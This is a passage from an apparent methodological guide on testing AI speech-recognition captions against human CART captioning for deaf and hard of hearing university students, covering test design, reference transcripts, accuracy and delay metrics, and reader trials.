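Universities can also reduce their own shortages. Lewandowski and Kinast say that colleges relying on a single agency have more trouble filling requests than those with several sources. They recommend contracts with two to four vendors, pay that matches the local market, and staff captioners. If a university has tried none of these, its usual supplier being busy doesn't show that human captioners are unavailable.

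If Texas Tech University can't find an interpreter for an event, it may consider live transcription or other technology instead. An evaluator of AI captions can take the same event-by-event approach by recording each failed search for a human captioner and comparing the software with no service only for that event.

For a student who already has CART, AI captions should have to match the promised service to pass. The evaluator should also record the service actually delivered and include some passages without captions as a minimum for comparison. Since the law compares the student with hearing classmates, a few of them should answer the same questions about the class.

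### Step three: choose the recordings

Vendors' accuracy figures often come from one person speaking clearly into a nearby microphone, which almost any modern system transcribes well. For *FFASR*, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) recorded 15 people reading sentences in an echo-free chamber, then used acoustic simulation to add the echoes and noise of 14 furnished rooms, including classrooms. Because the voices and sentences stayed the same, the rooms and noise account for nearly all of the difference in accuracy between the original and simulated recordings.

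| Condition | Average word error rate, 15 leading systems | Best and worst system |
|---|---|---|
| Close microphone, no echo | 4.4% | 3.8% to 5.4% |
| Room, little noise | 10.1% | 6.7% to 15.1% |
| Room, moderate noise | 20.5% | 13.9% to 29.5% |
| Room, heavy noise | 41.3% | 28.4% to 57.0% |

The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The best and worst systems performed almost equally well on clean audio, but in heavy noise the worst made twice as many errors as the best. Some small models that did well on clean speech also invented whole sentences during noise.

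Most of the team work for a company that sells room simulation software, but when they compared simulated with measured acoustics in one office, the error rates differed by only 1.7 percentage points on average. They tested only publicly released models, so the figures don't describe any particular commercial captioning product. Their speakers read aloud one at a time, without the interruptions of a real discussion. *RealClass* (2025) covers school classrooms, where a model trained on clean read speech had an error rate of about 40%. It attributes the mismatch to overlapping talk, noise, and the mix of children's and adults' voices.

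Transcription accuracy varies a great deal even among ordinary lectures. In *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions*, Kuhn, Kersken and colleagues (2024) ran eleven services in June 2023 on three-minute recordings of lectures with decent sound and only the presenter talking. The average error rate for native English speakers was 7.0%, but single English recordings ranged from no errors to 53.8%. Today's systems are better, but a test on two or three lectures could still happen to use speakers who are unusually easy or hard to transcribe.

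The evaluator should therefore sample from the student's own timetable, and cover:

- subjects with different vocabularies, including a session full of names, formulas or foreign words;
- the rooms where the student is taught, with the ventilation, projector and equipment running;
- the microphones the university will actually use, at the distances people will actually sit from them;
- discussion in which people interrupt each other, as well as lecturing;
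- a range of speakers, including second-language speakers, quiet students at the back, and anyone in the course with atypical speech or a speech device who agrees to take part.

The evaluator should draw the sessions at random before anyone sees a caption, then deliberately add some difficult moments. Results for the random sessions and the added moments should be kept separate, because the added moments are harder than a normal week. Sessions in which the connection failed should stay in the sample, because a student has to sit through those failures. Thompson and colleagues dropped clips with transmission faults, which was reasonable because they were studying caption scores.

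### Making the reference transcript

A reference transcript is the checked, correct text against which the evaluator scores both services. Mistakes in it cause the evaluator to mark one service's correct words as errors or to miss the other's real errors.

1. Record the session with extra microphones close to the speakers, so that the transcribers hear more than either service did. Everyone in the room has to consent. Stanford, for one, promises its lecturers that remote captioning produces no recording without their written permission.
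2. Write the rules first. They should cover false starts, numbers, contractions and spelling, and require punctuation, speaker names and important sounds. A scorer can strip these out later but can't put them back.
3. Have two people transcribe each passage separately, without seeing either service's captions.
4. Compare the two versions, count the words on which they differ, and settle each difference by listening again. A third person decides where they still disagree.
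5. Ask a subject specialist to check the technical terms, and ask speakers with atypical speech to confirm their own words.

If the count in step 4 shows that two careful people with good audio differ on 3% of the words in a lab session, a one-point gap between the services in that session means very little.

Error rates depend heavily on the spelling and formatting rules used in scoring. When Kuhn and colleagues scored their lecture transcripts as the services wrote them, the average error was 21.83%. It fell to 10.16% after they removed capitals and punctuation and standardized spellings and numbers. An evaluator who picks the rules after seeing the scores can change the result by more than most services differ from one another.

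Correcting a machine draft is quicker than typing a transcript from scratch, but it biases the test towards the system that wrote the draft. Kuhn and colleagues drafted their reference transcripts with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, and two people then corrected each draft. Whisper scored best in every language group, with 2.9% errors on native English lecturers. It may well have been the best system, but a tired corrector tends to accept a plausible wrong word, which is then scored as correct. Thompson and colleagues avoided this problem by having an outside company's staff check the reference captions, which two certified evaluators then corrected. If there is only time to correct a draft, it should come from a system that isn't being tested.

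### Running both services on the same class

Comparing last term's human captions with this term's automatic ones doesn't separate the effect of the service from the effects of the lecturer, room and topic. Surveys have the same weakness. In Hanuschock and Silverman's sample, 64% thought human captions were better than AI ones and 14% thought the reverse, but people were remembering different events. Running both services live on the same class avoids this problem.

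The software and the human captioner should receive the same microphone feed. If the software gets a new ceiling microphone and a remote captioner gets a laptop on the front desk, any difference in accuracy may come from the microphones. A captioner who normally sits in the room should still do so, because hearing the room directly is part of that service. Both should get the same slides and vocabulary list on the same day. In Kuhn and colleagues' lecture study, supplying a list cut the average error only from 8.6% to 8.1%, which could be due to chance, and no service caught every listed word. The list still matters because it contains the words a student will meet in the exam.

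The software has to run with the settings the student would get, and it has to run live, since the lecture study found error rates of 10.9% in live mode and 9.4% on complete recordings. The evaluator needs both screens recorded against one clock to know when each word appeared. Someone should also log outages, late starts and the product's version number, since vendors update their software without notice.

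The student keeps the captioner throughout the test, and the automatic captions run on a separate screen. Taking away a working accommodation to test its replacement would put the student's grade at risk. The captioner should know about the test and agree to it.

### A plan for a biology course

A hypothetical twelve-week biology course has two one-hour lectures, a one-hour seminar and a two-hour laboratory class each week. One student is deaf and uses CART, one stutters, and one has ADHD and uses slides and a recorder. The university wants to replace the captioner with automatic captions and give all three students AI notes.

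Laboratories need special attention. *Evaluating the Feasibility of Augmented Reality to Support Communication Access* (Mathew and Peiris, 2026) describes communication barriers for deaf students as particularly acute there. A student may be watching a pipette while the instructor walks about and a fume cupboard runs.

The evaluator meets the three students in the first week, and they agree on this list.

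| Need | Test | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a lecture, and tell "mitosis" from "meiosis" | Questions on each passage straight after reading it live; a count of wrong technical terms | Lectures, including stretches where the lecturer faces the board |
| Answer a seminar question in time | Time from the end of the question to its full appearance on screen; whether the group had moved on | Seminars with quick exchanges and interruptions |
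| Act on a safety warning | Whether the warning appeared, correctly, before the step it concerned | Lab briefings, and warnings during the work with equipment on |
| Have one's own argument reach a classmate | Share of the student's sentences whose meaning survives in the captions | Seminar contributions by the student who stutters, who checks the reference |
| Study for the exam | Notes checked against a list of the session's main points and against the reference | Whole lectures and seminars |
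| Check a figure or a quotation | Finding a given statement in the saved text and comparing words, numbers and speaker | Passages with concentrations, dates or assignment instructions |

The evaluator draws four lectures, four seminars and four labs at random and runs both services in all twelve. Two people transcribe two ten-minute passages from each session, one drawn at random and one containing a moment from the list, such as a safety briefing. That makes four hours of audio, or about 36,000 words if people talk at lecture speed throughout. The notes test needs whole sessions, so a biology lecturer lists the main points from the full recordings. Whether twelve sessions are enough depends on how large a shortfall the university will accept.

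The pass mark is based on the performance of a captioner who has had full preparation. The AI notes are compared with a trained note-taker's notes for the deaf student, and with the slides and recorder for the student with ADHD, because those are the supports each would lose.

### Three mistakes and how they show in the results

Testing only lectures can hide higher error rates in seminars and labs. The sign is that every system and recording scores within a point or two of the others while students complain about the seminar. Suppose errors in the biology course run at 5% in lectures, 15% in seminars and 25% in labs. A lecture-only test would give 5%, but the average across the course's five weekly hours, weighted by the time spent in each type of class, is 15%. The 25% rate in labs would also worry anyone responsible for safety.

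**Building the reference from one competitor's draft.** The system that supplied the draft comes first, often by a small margin, and its typical errors are missing from its error list. Whisper, for example, tends to drop repeated words, which Kuhn and colleagues watched for when correcting its drafts. To check for this bias, two people transcribe a few passages from scratch and the evaluator rescores every system against them. If the error rate rises for the system that supplied the draft but doesn't change for the others, the original reference was biased towards it.

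When evaluators test the software and the captioner under different conditions, they most often send the software a finished recording while the captioner works live. The transcript then doesn't record when each word appeared on screen, so they cannot measure the software's delay. If only the software received the vocabulary list, the captioner makes more errors than usual on names and technical terms but not elsewhere.

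## Scoring the text and its delay

After both services have captioned the same passages, the evaluator compares each text with the reference transcript. The main scores for caption text are word error rate, ACE2 and NER. They can rank the two services in opposite orders, and none of them includes delay, so the evaluator has to measure it separately.

### Word error rate

Scoring software lines up the captions with the reference and finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other. The word error rate (WER) is

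WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of wrong words (substitutions), D the number of missing words (deletions), I the number of added words (insertions) and N the number of words spoken. Zero is a perfect match, and the rate can go above 100% because captions can add any number of words.

Suppose a lab instructor says, "Do not add the acid before the water has cooled." If the captions of this ten-word sentence drop "not", the one deletion gives a WER of 1/10, or 10%. If they show "is cooled" instead of "has cooled", the one substitution also gives a WER of 10%. The first error turns the sentence into an instruction to add acid to hot water, while the second would not change what any student does.

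WER also counts good editing as error. RIT's C-Print example cuts 26 words to 20, so its WER is at least 23% even though the meaning survives. CART captioners condense too, though less. In *The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English*, Romero-Fresco and Fresno scored stenographers' captions from 2020. The captions were on average 10.9% shorter than the speech, which alone puts their WER at about 11%, yet they averaged 99.1 out of 100 on NER.

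### ACE2

Automated Caption Evaluation (ACE) gives more weight to errors that are likely to mislead, without a human rater. Kafle and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions*, published the formula for the first version. Each error gets an impact score:

Impact = 0.65 × unpredictability + 0.35 × distance in meaning

Unpredictability is how hard it is for a language model to guess the spoken word from the words around it. Distance in meaning is how much the spoken word and the word in the caption differ in meaning. The weights come from an earlier study in which 30 deaf and hard of hearing people answered questions about texts with recognition errors. A sentence's score is its largest impact divided by (log N − log n), where N is the number of words and n is the number of errors. The score therefore depends mostly on the worst error, which counts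 for less in a longer sentence.

In one of their examples, two captions of a 20-word sentence each contain five errors, for a WER of 25%. The first has "relief worker" for "the lead recruiter" and "chains" for "teams", and scores 0.65. The second has lost only small words such as "on" and "of", and gets a better score of 0.28.

The first ACE could score the dangerous error in the acid sentence as a mild one. Both versions of the sentence have one error in ten words, so only their impact scores differ. A dropped word has no replacement to compare it with, so the first ACE sets its distance at 0.05 per letter. For "not" that is 0.15, which adds only about 0.05 to the impact. The rest of the impact depends on how unpredictable the word is, and "not" is easy to guess in "Do ___ add the acid". Predictable words count for less because readers can supply them, but "Do add the acid" has no visible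 gap to prompt readers to do so.

ACE2, the second version, uses neural language models that draw on more context to estimate a word's importance. Research on live television captions has questioned how well it transfers to broadcasts, but *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television* (2024) notes that its developers built it for meetings and classrooms. An evaluator planning to use it should first run the acid sentence and a few dozen like it through the software to see whether a lost negation gets a bad score.

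### NER

For NER, trained raters compare the captions with the speech and deduct points for each error according to its severity:

NER = (N − E − R) / N × 100

Here N is the number of words in the captions, E is the total deducted for editing errors and R the total for recognition errors. In the Canadian version, N includes punctuation marks, according to the country's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC (2016). GALMA's *Respeaking*, a guide from the Spanish research group behind the method, gives the weights, and Romero-Fresco and Martinez (2017), in *A Comparative Study of Accuracy in Live Subtitling*, give examples:

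- A minor error costs 0.25. The reader can still work out the meaning, as when "Four people are still missing" becomes "For people are still missing".
- A standard error costs 0.5. The text makes no sense or loses an idea, as when "a valuable asset" becomes "a buy you a bull asset".
- A serious error costs 1. The text is believable but false, as when "He never talks to Rudy" becomes "He never talks dirty".

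An edit that loses no information costs nothing.

Dropping "not" from the acid sentence is a serious error because it creates a believable false instruction. The caption has nine words and a full stop, so N is 10 and the score is (10 − 1)/10, or 90%. The caption with "is cooled" has an N of 11 and a minor error, so it scores (11 − 0.25)/11, or 97.7%. A lenient rater might deduct nothing and give it 100%. Either way, the NER scores for the two errors are clearly different.

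That separation almost disappears over a longer passage. Ten minutes of lecture contain about 1,500 words, so the usual pass mark of 98 allows 30 points of deductions. The text could contain 30 serious errors, or three believable falsehoods a minute, and still pass. A single reversed safety warning lowers the 100-point score by less than 0.07.

NER also penalizes missing speech only lightly. Leaving out a whole independent idea deducts only 0.5, and N counts only the words in the captions. If a lecture had 100 sentences, each with 15 words and one idea, captions that left out 37 of the sentences and got the rest right would still score 98. In a 2018 test on British television, respoken captions were 39% shorter than the speech and still averaged 97, according to Romero-Fresco and Fresno. An evaluator who uses NER should therefore also report the share of spoken sentences that appeared in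 the captions.

Which service looks better can depend on the score. On their 70 television clips, Thompson and colleagues measured an average WER of 33.8% for the broadcast captions and 17.2% for the automatic ones, so the automatic captions had about half as many errors. On NER the broadcast captions were slightly ahead, 95.3 to 94.3. Broadcast captions often lost whole stretches of speech, while many of the automatic captions' deductions were for missing speaker labels, wrong punctuation and wrong descriptions of sounds. Readers may not agree with any of these scores. The evaluator should choose which scores to use before seeing any results.

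### What the scores leave out and what they cost

| Score | Leaves out | Work needed once there is a reference transcript |
|---|---|---|
| WER | Severity, punctuation, speaker names, sounds, delay | Almost none, since software does the scoring |
| ACE2 | Punctuation, speaker names, sounds, delay | Someone matches captions to the reference sentence by sentence, then software does the scoring |
| NER | Delay, except as a rater's comment | Trained raters judge every difference, with the recording to hand |

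Punctuation can be a large part of the difference between services. In the 2018 television test, it accounted for 44% of the errors in automatic captions, some of which had no punctuation at all. *OpenWER* (Kuhn and Zimmermann, 2026) describes free software that includes punctuation and capitals in the comparison and reports a separate error rate for each. In its test of ten systems on short read-aloud clips, Speechmatics had the lowest word error rate, 8.8%, but a punctuation error rate of 21.1%. Amazon's rates were 11.1% and 11.5%. Speaker labels and sounds still need a manual check, in which the tester lists every change of speaker and every important sound in the reference and ticks off those that the captions show.

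NER is by far the most labour-intensive of the three. For a Canadian trial, ten candidates qualified as raters by scoring six ten-minute excerpts, and the aim was for each to come within 0.09 points of an outside assessment (GALMA's *NER certification for the assessment of live captioning quality in Canada*). That is close agreement on the total, but over 1,500 words one serious error changes the score by less than 0.09 points, so two raters could both qualify and still disagree about whether the acid warning was reversed.

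### Language models as NER raters

*The use of artificial intelligence in the assessment of live subtitling quality* (Romero-Fresco, Alonso Amigo and Alonso Bacigalupe, 2024) describes an attempt to automate the rating of subtitle errors with OpenAI's models. Given only written instructions and examples, the models agreed with human raters on the severity of 71% of errors, including 10 of 12 serious ones. The models could not reliably tell "standard" errors from "serious" ones until the researchers renamed the categories "nonsensical information" and "misleading information".

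The team then trained GPT-3.5 further on errors that people had already scored. On tests of 40 to 100 minutes, its totals differed from the human totals by 0.05 to 0.25 points, while human raters differ from each other by about 0.1.

A model that is too harsh on commas and too lenient on false statements can still arrive at the right total, so matching totals is weaker evidence than it looks. The models also lacked context. When a teacher at a whiteboard said "I'm not a good drawer" and the caption read "draw", the software marked a serious error, though anyone watching would have understood. The human scores used for training were inconsistent, since some raters deduct for a missing comma after "However" and others don't.

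Today's models are much stronger than GPT-3.5 and can process images, so they may well do better. An evaluator can easily check a model by planting known errors, such as lost negations and changed doses, in a correct transcript and counting how many it marks as serious. If the model catches nearly all of them, it can score the whole test. A trained person can then review every error it marks as serious and a random sample of the other differences.

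### Measuring delay word by word

Published delay figures are often a single average per recording. Thompson and colleagues, for example, give 8.5 seconds for broadcast captions. A classroom test needs the delay of each word, because a student who wants to answer a question has to wait for its last word.

1. Mark the moment at which the speaker finishes each word in the reference. Alignment software can do this from the audio and the transcript, and a person should check a sample.
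2. From the screen recording, note when each word first appears and when it last changes. The software's own log is not enough, because the network and the display add time.
3. Match caption words to spoken words by time as well as spelling. Kafle and Huenerfauth needed this because their recogniser had turned "send it off" into "son-in-law", which has no word-for-word match.
4. Subtract the time of speaking from both times on screen. This gives a first delay and a settled delay for each word.
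5. Report the median, the delay that 95% of words stay within, and the longest. Words that never appear have no delay, so count them separately. Otherwise a service could improve its figures by dropping difficult words.

The settled delay matters because live software revises its text. Suppose nine words of the acid warning appear correctly one second after the instructor says them, but "not" appears only after four seconds, when the software corrects itself. The student reads "Do add the acid" for almost three seconds, even though the average delay is 1.3 seconds and the final transcript is perfect.

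Kuhn and colleagues mention two proposed measures of how much provisional text changes, but no standard one. The evaluator can count the words that changed after appearing and list any change that reversed the meaning.

### Why live text is less accurate

Live software often has to display a word before it receives the later words that would identify it. After "add the", for example, the sound could be "base" or "bass". Waiting for more audio reduces such errors but delays the captions. The 1.5-point gap between live and finished recordings in the lecture study by Kuhn and colleagues may differ in an actual lecture, because their live test sent the recordings faster than real time.

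Accuracy and delay have to be measured in the same run. Otherwise, a vendor could truthfully quote its accuracy at a slow setting and its delay at a fast one, even though no student would get both at once.

### Worst minutes and important words

If the captions for a one-hour class have a 4% error rate for 57 minutes and a 60% error rate for the other three, the average is 6.8%. A class with steady, mostly harmless errors throughout can have the same average. But if the lecturer in the first class explained the assignment during the three bad minutes, a student relying on the captions missed it.

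To find the stretches with the most errors, the evaluator scores each session in one-minute blocks and reports the worst blocks alongside the average. Someone then compares the worst blocks with the reference to see what the student would have missed. A minute of speech has only about 150 words, so a few errors change its score a lot, and both services need to be scored on the same minutes. In a silent minute, the reference has no words (N = 0), so WER is undefined. Any text that appears then is invented, and the evaluator should count those words separately.

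Errors in important words should be counted separately. Before seeing any captions, two people mark every technical term, name, number and negation in the reference, including contractions such as "can't". The evaluator then counts how many of each type the captions got wrong, and how many they added that nobody said. *From Speech to Subtitles* (2025), which tested 50 hours of Italian television, also measured the recognition of names and other entities separately from WER. In the 2018 television test, names and small words such as prepositions and contractions were among the words most often misrecognized.

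For the 80 minutes of lab passages in the biology course, the results might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Item | Number in reference | Captioner's errors | Software's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 12,000 | 480 (4%) | 720 (6%) |
| Technical terms | 400 | 12 (3%) | 88 (22%) |
| Names | 50 | 3 (6%) | 14 (28%) |
| Numbers and units | 150 | 3 (2%) | 9 (6%) |
| Negations | 100 | 1 (1%) | 4 (4%) |
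| Words in the worst minute | 150 | 21 (14%) | 78 (52%) |

The overall gap is two percentage points, but the software gets more than a fifth of the technical terms wrong. Below the table, the evaluator should print every wrong number and negation in full, beside the correct version. A lecturer can read four sentences whose meaning was reversed in a minute and say which ones matter.

The software's own confidence scores cannot replace this check. Kuhn and Zimmermann found at best a moderate correlation between a system's confidence score for a word and whether the word was correct.

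A short test can also miss rare errors. If four hours of captions contain 300 negations and the software gets every one right, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of trials. If negations are as frequent in the rest of the course, its 60 hours would contain 4,500 of them, and as many as about 45 could be wrong.

### Accuracy figures from 2023 to 2026

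Kuhn and colleagues' 2024 study, which tested eleven services on university lectures, is still a useful model, but its figures date from June 2023. No service was consistently the best, and seven different services came first on at least one of the 30 recordings. Kuhn and colleagues concluded that it is hard to give a single reliable accuracy figure for a service, even on fairly similar recordings.

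At the time, most commercial services combined separate models for sounds, vocabulary and word order, whereas newer systems generate the transcript in one process and use much more context. The error rates reported in 2025 and 2026 come from different kinds of speech, so they don't show a simple fall in errors. They range from the 4.4% that Saini and colleagues measured on clean read speech to the 40% that *RealClass* reported for school classrooms. Error rates also vary with the material within a single study. Thompson and colleagues found that automatic captions had an error rate of 9.8% on financial programmes, compared with 17.2% across all their television clips.

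Whisper had a 2.9% error rate on the lectures in 2023 and 12.9% on Kuhn and Zimmermann's clips in December 2024. The clips came from Common Voice, a public collection of sentences read by volunteers, so the two figures don't show whether Whisper improved. NER scores are also hard to compare across studies. Automatic captions averaged 95.7 in the 2018 British test and 94.3 in Thompson and colleagues' American test, where raters followed US captioning guidelines.

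None of these figures describes the product a university would buy today, which may be better than anything in these tests.

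## Testing captions with deaf and hard of hearing readers

Caption scores describe the text but don't show whether a deaf student could follow the class or how tired the student was afterwards. To find that out, the evaluator has people read captions from both services, rate them, and answer questions about what the speakers said.

A university probably needs two trials. In a panel trial, a couple of dozen readers watch recorded passages from the course, which produces enough answers to compare the services. In a classroom trial, the student who will depend on the captions uses both services in their own classes while the captioner keeps working. The panel can show that a service works for most readers, but the legal duty is to the particular student, so that result shouldn't override a week of poor captions in the student's own classes.

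### Recruiting the readers

The panel should include people who sign and people who don't, people who listen while they read, and a range of reading ability. Advertising for them online is risky because paid surveys attract impostors, some of whom now use AI to fill in the answers. For their 2026 study, Thompson and colleagues at Gallaudet University, which teaches mainly deaf and hard of hearing students, asked each online volunteer to join a five-minute video call in the volunteer's preferred language. The caller checked each volunteer's identity and eligibility, and whether those who had reported using American Sign Language (ASL) could sign. Each participant then received a personal link to the survey. People whom the team met at deaf community events could skip the call.

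The checks had drawbacks, because many people who passed the screening never took the survey and the team judged the cost of recruiting in person unsustainable. A disability office can recruit more easily because it already knows who its deaf students are, but those students may worry that they will lose their captioner if they praise the software. Somebody outside the office should run the trial and promise in writing that nothing a student does in it will change their accommodation.

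Readers should be able to take the questions in sign language as well as in written English. Thompson's team had deaf colleagues translate every question into ASL, and participants chose the version they wanted. In the second of the two studies in *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television*, also from Gallaudet, each participant worked with an experimenter fluent in their preferred way of communicating, and nearly all took a short English test at the end. The test helps show whether a wrong answer came from the captions or whether the reader would have struggled with the same passage in perfect English. Readers should also be free to sign their answers, because reading the captions already depends on their English and a written quiz would test it again.

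### What each reader watches

Each reader should see both kinds of captions, because people use rating scales very differently. In the 2026 study, participants' ratings of a single video often had a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2 points on a seven-point scale, which is larger than any average difference between the two kinds. But nobody should see the same passage twice, since they would remember it. Usually, half the readers see passage A with the human captions and passage B with the automatic ones, and the other half see the reverse.

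Readers shouldn't know which service produced the captions, because their opinion of the service may affect their ratings. In focus groups for a 2025 study by Kuhn and colleagues, deaf and hard of hearing participants described automatic captions as "very irritating" but called human captioners' mistakes "forgivable".

Testers should include some passages with near-perfect captions, without telling the readers. In the pilot for *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television*, 22 deaf and hard of hearing people rated professionally made captions 5.28 out of 7 on average. For each of the four clips, some participants reported errors, and for two of the clips, half did. Without near-perfect captions for comparison, an evaluator could mistake a rating of 5.3 for a mediocre result when it is about as high as these readers give.

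Readers also need to be able to adjust how the captions are displayed. Nearly half of Thompson's participants moved the captions, and most changed the text size or line length. Display can affect understanding as well as comfort. *Helping Students Keep Up with Real-Time Captions* reports that deaf and hard of hearing students scored 14.6% higher on comprehension tests when the display highlighted the last word they had read. In *The Benefit to the Deaf of Real-Time Captions*, students did 4.3% better on a memory test with four lines of captions than with two. The test should therefore apply each reader's chosen settings to both services, or evaluators could mistake a better screen layout for better captions.

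The captions should play once, as they would in class. Thompson's participants could replay a clip as often as they wanted, which is reasonable in a television survey, but a student can't replay a seminar. The human captions should be the ones that appeared on screen live, without later corrections. *Social, Environmental, and Technical* (2021), a study of captioning in small groups, notes that the 98% accuracy usually claimed for CART includes corrections made afterwards, and that live accuracy is lower.

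### Ratings, comprehension and effort

Ratings miss believable errors because readers don't notice them. Someone who reads "Do add the acid" when the speaker said "Do not add the acid" may rate the captions highly and come away with a dangerous instruction. Comprehension questions catch such errors. The evaluator should write them from the reference transcript before seeing either service's captions, and include some about negations, numbers and who said what. A few people who never saw the class should try the questions first so that the evaluator can drop any they can guess. The hearing classmates' scores on the same questions show how much students understand with full access to the speech.

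Thompson and colleagues asked people only how good the captions were and how much they had understood, after a focus group said that two questions per clip was the limit. They also argue that a viewer's own experience should come before quiz results. This argument has considerable merit, and the court in *Argenyi* likewise gave special weight to the disabled person's own account. But quizzes and self-reports reveal different failures. If a reader answers well but reports being worn out, as K.M. did, the service takes too much effort to use. If a reader is happy with the captions but answers badly, the evaluator should show them what the captions got wrong and ask for their opinion again.

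To measure effort, the evaluator can use the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental demand, time pressure and frustration, among other things. The raw version averages the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. Thirty-second clips are too short to tire readers, so they should fill it in after an hour of captions, and the student in the classroom trial should also fill it in at the end of the day. Even perfect word-for-word captions can take a lot of effort to read. *Accessibility Evaluation of Classroom Captions* (Kushalnagar et al., 2013) found that 240 recorded lectures averaged 169 words a minute, and it cites research that puts a comfortable pace for reading captions at about 145.

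A panel for the biology course might have 24 readers. Each watches eight five-minute passages, four with each service, and answers five questions on each passage, for 960 answers in all. Because each reader contributes 40 answers, the answers aren't all independent, and the statistical analysis has to allow for that. The panel can't test conversation, so in the classroom trial someone also asks the student questions and records whether the student replies before the discussion moves on.

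### Ratings of television captions at Gallaudet

The 2026 study is the best evidence so far on how readers rate automatic captions. All 216 participants used captions regularly, though 28 were hearing. The team made four versions of each of 70 television clips of up to two minutes, using either the broadcast captions or automatic ones, with or without a delay. The automatic captions came from AppTek, which supplies broadcasters. Each time they took the survey, participants watched 16 clips, four in each version. Because 86 people took it a second time with new clips, the team collected 4,832 ratings of caption quality and as many of understanding.

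| Captions | Delay | Quality, out of 7 | Understanding, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | None | 5.09 | 5.65 |
| Broadcast | As aired, 8.5 seconds on average | 3.66 | 4.74 |
| Automatic | None | 5.20 | 5.70 |
| Automatic | 2 seconds | 4.81 | 5.49 |

The small difference in quality between the two sources without delay could be due to chance. Among the broadcast clips, longer delays went with bigger drops in rating (a correlation of −0.55). One participant described losing the rest of the conversation while trying to work out why people on screen were reacting. Another preferred captions with mistakes to late ones, unless a large chunk was missing.

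Delay bothered hard of hearing participants more than deaf participants, and they rated the delayed broadcast captions about two points below the same captions without delay. Hard of hearing and hearing participants also favoured the automatic captions more than deaf participants did. Participants under 35 rated automatic captions higher than older participants did, but the difference was clear only when there was no delay. The team calls these comparisons exploratory. They give universities a reason to report results separately for readers who listen and readers who don't, because a single average could hide that a service suits only one group.

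The team also compared the ratings with each clip's WER, ACE2 and NER scores. A correlation of 0 would mean that a score does not help predict viewers' ratings, and 1 or −1 would mean that it predicts them perfectly. WER and ACE2 rise with errors, so their correlations are negative.

| Score | Correlation with quality ratings, broadcast captions | Same, automatic captions |
|---|---|---|
| WER | −0.69 | −0.39 |
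| ACE2 | −0.63 | −0.29 |
| NER | 0.65 | 0.38 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that a score accounts for. WER accounts for 47% of the variation between broadcast clips but only 15% between clips with automatic captions. ACE2 accounts for about 8% on automatic captions, although its developers designed it for speech recognition. NER takes a lot of labour but did no better than WER.

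### Why no score is neutral yet

Thompson and colleagues conclude that none of the three scores is neutral between human and automatic captions. They require a neutral score to favour neither source when viewers see no difference, and to separate good captions from bad ones equally well for both.

All three metrics failed the first requirement. Viewers rated the two caption sources nearly the same, but WER strongly favoured the automatic captions and ACE2 clearly favoured them too. NER slightly favoured the other source, with the smallest bias of the three. The second failure was that all three scores correlated much more weakly with viewers' ratings for automatic captions.

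A narrower spread of scores can't fully explain the weak correlations for the automatic clips. If those clips were all of similar quality, no score could sort them well, and WER and ACE2 did vary less across them than across the broadcast clips. But NER varied more across the automatic clips, and its correlation still fell from 0.65 to 0.38.

The results also raise a doubt about the usual NER pass mark. Only 15 of the 140 sets of captions reached 98, yet viewers gave both sources about 5 out of 7 when there was no delay. That is close to the 5.28 that near-perfect captions received in the 2024 pilot, which would suggest that viewers don't mind most of the errors that keep captions below 98. The comparison is loose, however, because the pilot used different people and clips and had no sound. The 2026 study had no near-perfect captions, so it doesn't show whether 5 out of 7 is nearly as good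 as captions get or merely tolerable.

A university can't use the study as proof that automatic captions match CART, for several reasons.

- Participants judged their own understanding, and nobody checked it. A viewer who missed a reversed statement would have reported understanding it.
- The sample was highly educated. About 77% had at least a bachelor's degree and 87% rated their English as high, while hard of hearing people and people who don't sign were underrepresented.
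- Nobody knows how the broadcasters made their captions. Some may have been automatic, and transmission may have added errors. The study therefore compares one company's automatic captions with whatever was on television.
- The team created the two-second delay by shifting the timing of finished captions. Viewers never saw words change after they appeared, as they often do in live software.
- A television viewer never has to answer. Captions two seconds late lost only 0.4 points here, but the same two seconds matter more to a student who wants to object before someone else speaks.

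### Correcting automatic captions live

Speech recognition corrected by a person might be cheaper than CART and better than software alone. The main recent test is a 2025 study by Kuhn and colleagues, in which groups of three volunteers working at the same time cut the word error rate from 9.3% to 6.2%. The ten-minute German video had 1,381 words, so each group removed about 43 errors, or roughly four a minute, and left about 86. Punctuation errors also fell by 23%, although the team had told the volunteers to ignore them.

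How the volunteers divided the work made no significant difference to accuracy. Some groups edited freely, some took turns with short sections, and in others certain members heard the sound 10 or 20 seconds late so that they could catch what the rest missed. Average WER was between 5.8% and 6.5% for all the arrangements. Correcting was also much harder than watching, with volunteers averaging 44 on the Task Load Index against 13 for people who only watched the video. Kuhn's team concludes that dedicated people should do the correcting, not members of the audience.

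To find out whether a 6.2% error rate is good enough, the team showed the same video to deaf and hard of hearing people, with captions at four error rates. The 24 people who gave complete answers rated captions with 2.2% and 4.9% errors as significantly easier to understand than captions with 9.5% and 14.7%. The team therefore describes the corrected captions' error rate as similar to those that readers rated well. But 6.2% falls between the two groups, and no reader rated the corrected captions themselves. Each quarter of the video also had a different error rate, so a harder passage could also have lowered a rating. The test used a single professional speaker with good sound, and correctors would have more to do in a seminar.

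Having people correct the captions still seems worth pursuing. Readers in the focus groups valued human effort on their captions, and a trained corrector would probably do better than a student trying it for the first time. A university trying this should test the corrected captions as a third service in the reader trial. It should also log when each correction reaches the screen, because a correction that appears ten seconds late improves the saved transcript but doesn't help someone who has already read the wrong word.

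### Trust in captions that readers can't check

Unlike the television studies, Hughes, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested automatic captions in conversation, in *Assessing the Role of Medical Caption Technology to Support Physician-Patient Communication*. Ten deaf and hard of hearing adults who prefer spoken English went through mock doctor's visits about back pain, headache and high blood pressure. Medical students in surgical masks played the doctor, and two tablets showed patient and doctor live captions from Google's speech recognition.

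Participants said they trusted the captions completely or somewhat after 26 of the 29 visits, and they found them easy to watch while talking in 26 visits. They were satisfied after 22 visits. Several said the captions spared them the strain of lip-reading, which the masks had made impossible. For these patients, the realistic alternative may have been no captions at all, since the team notes that hospitals arrange interpreters for signers far more reliably than captions for people who speak.

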